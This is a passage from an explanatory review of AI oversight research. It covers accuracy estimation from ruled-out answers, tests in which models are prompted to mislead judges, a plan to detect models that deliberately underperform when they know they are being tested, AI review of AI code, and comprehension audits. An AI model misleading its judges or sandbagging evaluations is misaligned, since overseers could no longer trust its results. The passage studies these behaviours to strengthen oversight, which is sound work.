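The "no" replies are enough to estimate the model's accuracy, A. When the model is right, it never picks the ruled-out answer. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that this is the ruled-out one is 1 / (K − 1). So

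rate of picking the ruled-out answer = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and therefore

A = 1 − (K − 1) × rate of picking the ruled-out answer

With four options and a rate of 10%, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. The result doesn't depend on which wrong answers the model tends to choose.

A "no" carries less information than a correct answer, so the developer needs more of them. To get an equally precise estimate, the number of labels has to rise by a factor of

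1 + (K − 2) / A

This is about 3.9 for four options and an accuracy of 70%, and 71 for 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. Yin and colleagues tested the method on one such task, sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, and the estimates from "no" labels alone were very noisy.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, GPT-5 nano's accuracy was 78.0% when graded with the full answer key. Estimates from 300 ruled-out answers averaged 77.0%, but varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Ruled-out answers were more useful as a supplement, and adding them to 300 correct answers reduced the typical error from about 2.4 points to 1.8. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to choose between automatically designed AI agents, and the chosen agents outperformed human-designed ones.

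No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out answers from the answer keys, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how reliable real specialists would be. Several things could break the estimate:

- **Specialists choose what to reject.** Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and all its mistakes are the same tempting wrong answer. If specialists reject only obviously silly answers, the model never picks one, and the estimate is 100%. If they always reject the tempting answer, the estimate is 10%.
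- **Specialists make mistakes.** Suppose they wrongly reject 20% of the correct answers in their own fields. Out of 400 questions with four options, 100 go to the right specialist, who wrongly says "no" to 20. The other 300 also get a "no". A model that is right 70% of the time picks about 14 of the 20 and 30 of the 300, for a rate of 44 / 320 and an estimate of 59%. An equally accurate model whose mistakes included the specialists' own would pick none of the 20 and get 72%.
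- **No option is right.** If a patient has a disease that belongs to none of the four fields, every specialist says "no". The model is always wrong on such cases, but it picks the ruled-out answer only a quarter of the time, so the estimate is 25%.

Yin and colleagues point to existing variants of the method that handle biased or mistaken labels, but the developer would have to know something about the mistakes to use them. The method also adds nothing when a question has only two options, such as whether a system is safe, because a specialist who can rule out one option already knows the answer.

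### Waiting for the answer, or planting it

Research that finishes after a model's training data ends can test oversight as well as training. A judge could use debate or a critic to assess the model's prediction about an experiment, and the published result would show whether the judge was right. The model's training data can't contain that result, and the score doesn't depend on expert opinion.

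Tests that use recently published results as the right answers soon become unusable, because newer models will have been trained on those results. A judge who follows the field may also know them already, and the model must be unable to look them up. Published results can also be wrong, especially in fields where experiments are hard to repeat.

Testers can also create a known answer by making a model mislead the judge and counting how often the judge notices. Debate does this automatically, because one side usually has to defend a false answer. Engels and colleagues prompted models to do it. They say training models to mislead would be more realistic, but they couldn't retrain many of the commercial models they used. A judge who notices when a prompted model is misleading might still be fooled by one that has learned from thousands of attempts.

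In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) plans to train a model to answer questions about another model's behaviour, such as whether it deliberately does worse when it knows that somebody is testing it. Code would provide the known answers. For this question, a program could give the second model a set of tasks, with and without a label marking them as a safety evaluation, and have a third model grade the replies from 0 to 10. If the label lowers the average grade by more than 1.5 points, the answer is yes. Running such programs would supply any number of training examples.

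Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be wrong. This is true of each program's output, but someone still has to decide whether the program measures what the question means, as a mathematician has to check that a statement in Lean matches the theorem. In this example, the answer also depends on the third model's grades. The work was still a plan in July 2026.

### What AI companies use

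*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Ronald Bodkin and two co-authors, October 2026) claims that no leading AI company has documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. This claim is about what companies have published, and they don't have to publish how they train their models.

The companies' own research fits the claim but also shows some movement towards practical use. OpenAI tried its critics on real ChatGPT training data, and Anthropic tried a weak-to-strong method with its production training system. Both were research trials rather than routine steps in training every new model. Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress, despite considerable effort, on training AI agents to do hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks reliably, so the companies may not yet have a method worth relying on.

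AI models already check a lot of AI work. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also describe a post in which Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote that the company's safeguards include automatic reviews and that people step in only for exceptions. An OpenAI researcher wrote that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read another's output. In these cases there may be no human verdict for scalable oversight to improve.

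### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues think that the amount of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand. They propose checking whether the people responsible for a piece of work still understand it:

1. Independent auditors choose an experiment, a component or a change, partly at random and partly because of warning signs such as little human review.
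2. They study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice, so that nobody has time to catch up on work they didn't understand when they approved it.
3. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defence, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers.
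4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important aspect, at least one person has to understand it.

After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until its staff can show they understand it. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. The people in the meeting shouldn't face disciplinary action, and they can appeal.

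A company wouldn't need to audit everything to discover a widespread problem. If a share f of its work would fail, and the auditors choose n pieces at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits every three months would therefore almost certainly find a failure if 25% of the company's work were understood by no one. If the share were 5%, they would have only a 58% chance of finding one, so the auditors also look for warning signs.

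Some evidence suggests that such audits could be useful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well, and an older study in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedding outside evaluators, who might have enough access to carry out the audits.

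But people can understand a piece of work and still be wrong about it. The audits also don't require staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, or to understand its internals better than the rest of the industry does. Bodkin and colleagues make this exception because nobody could meet a higher standard yet. A team could therefore pass an audit of its safety research without knowing why the model behaved well in the tests.
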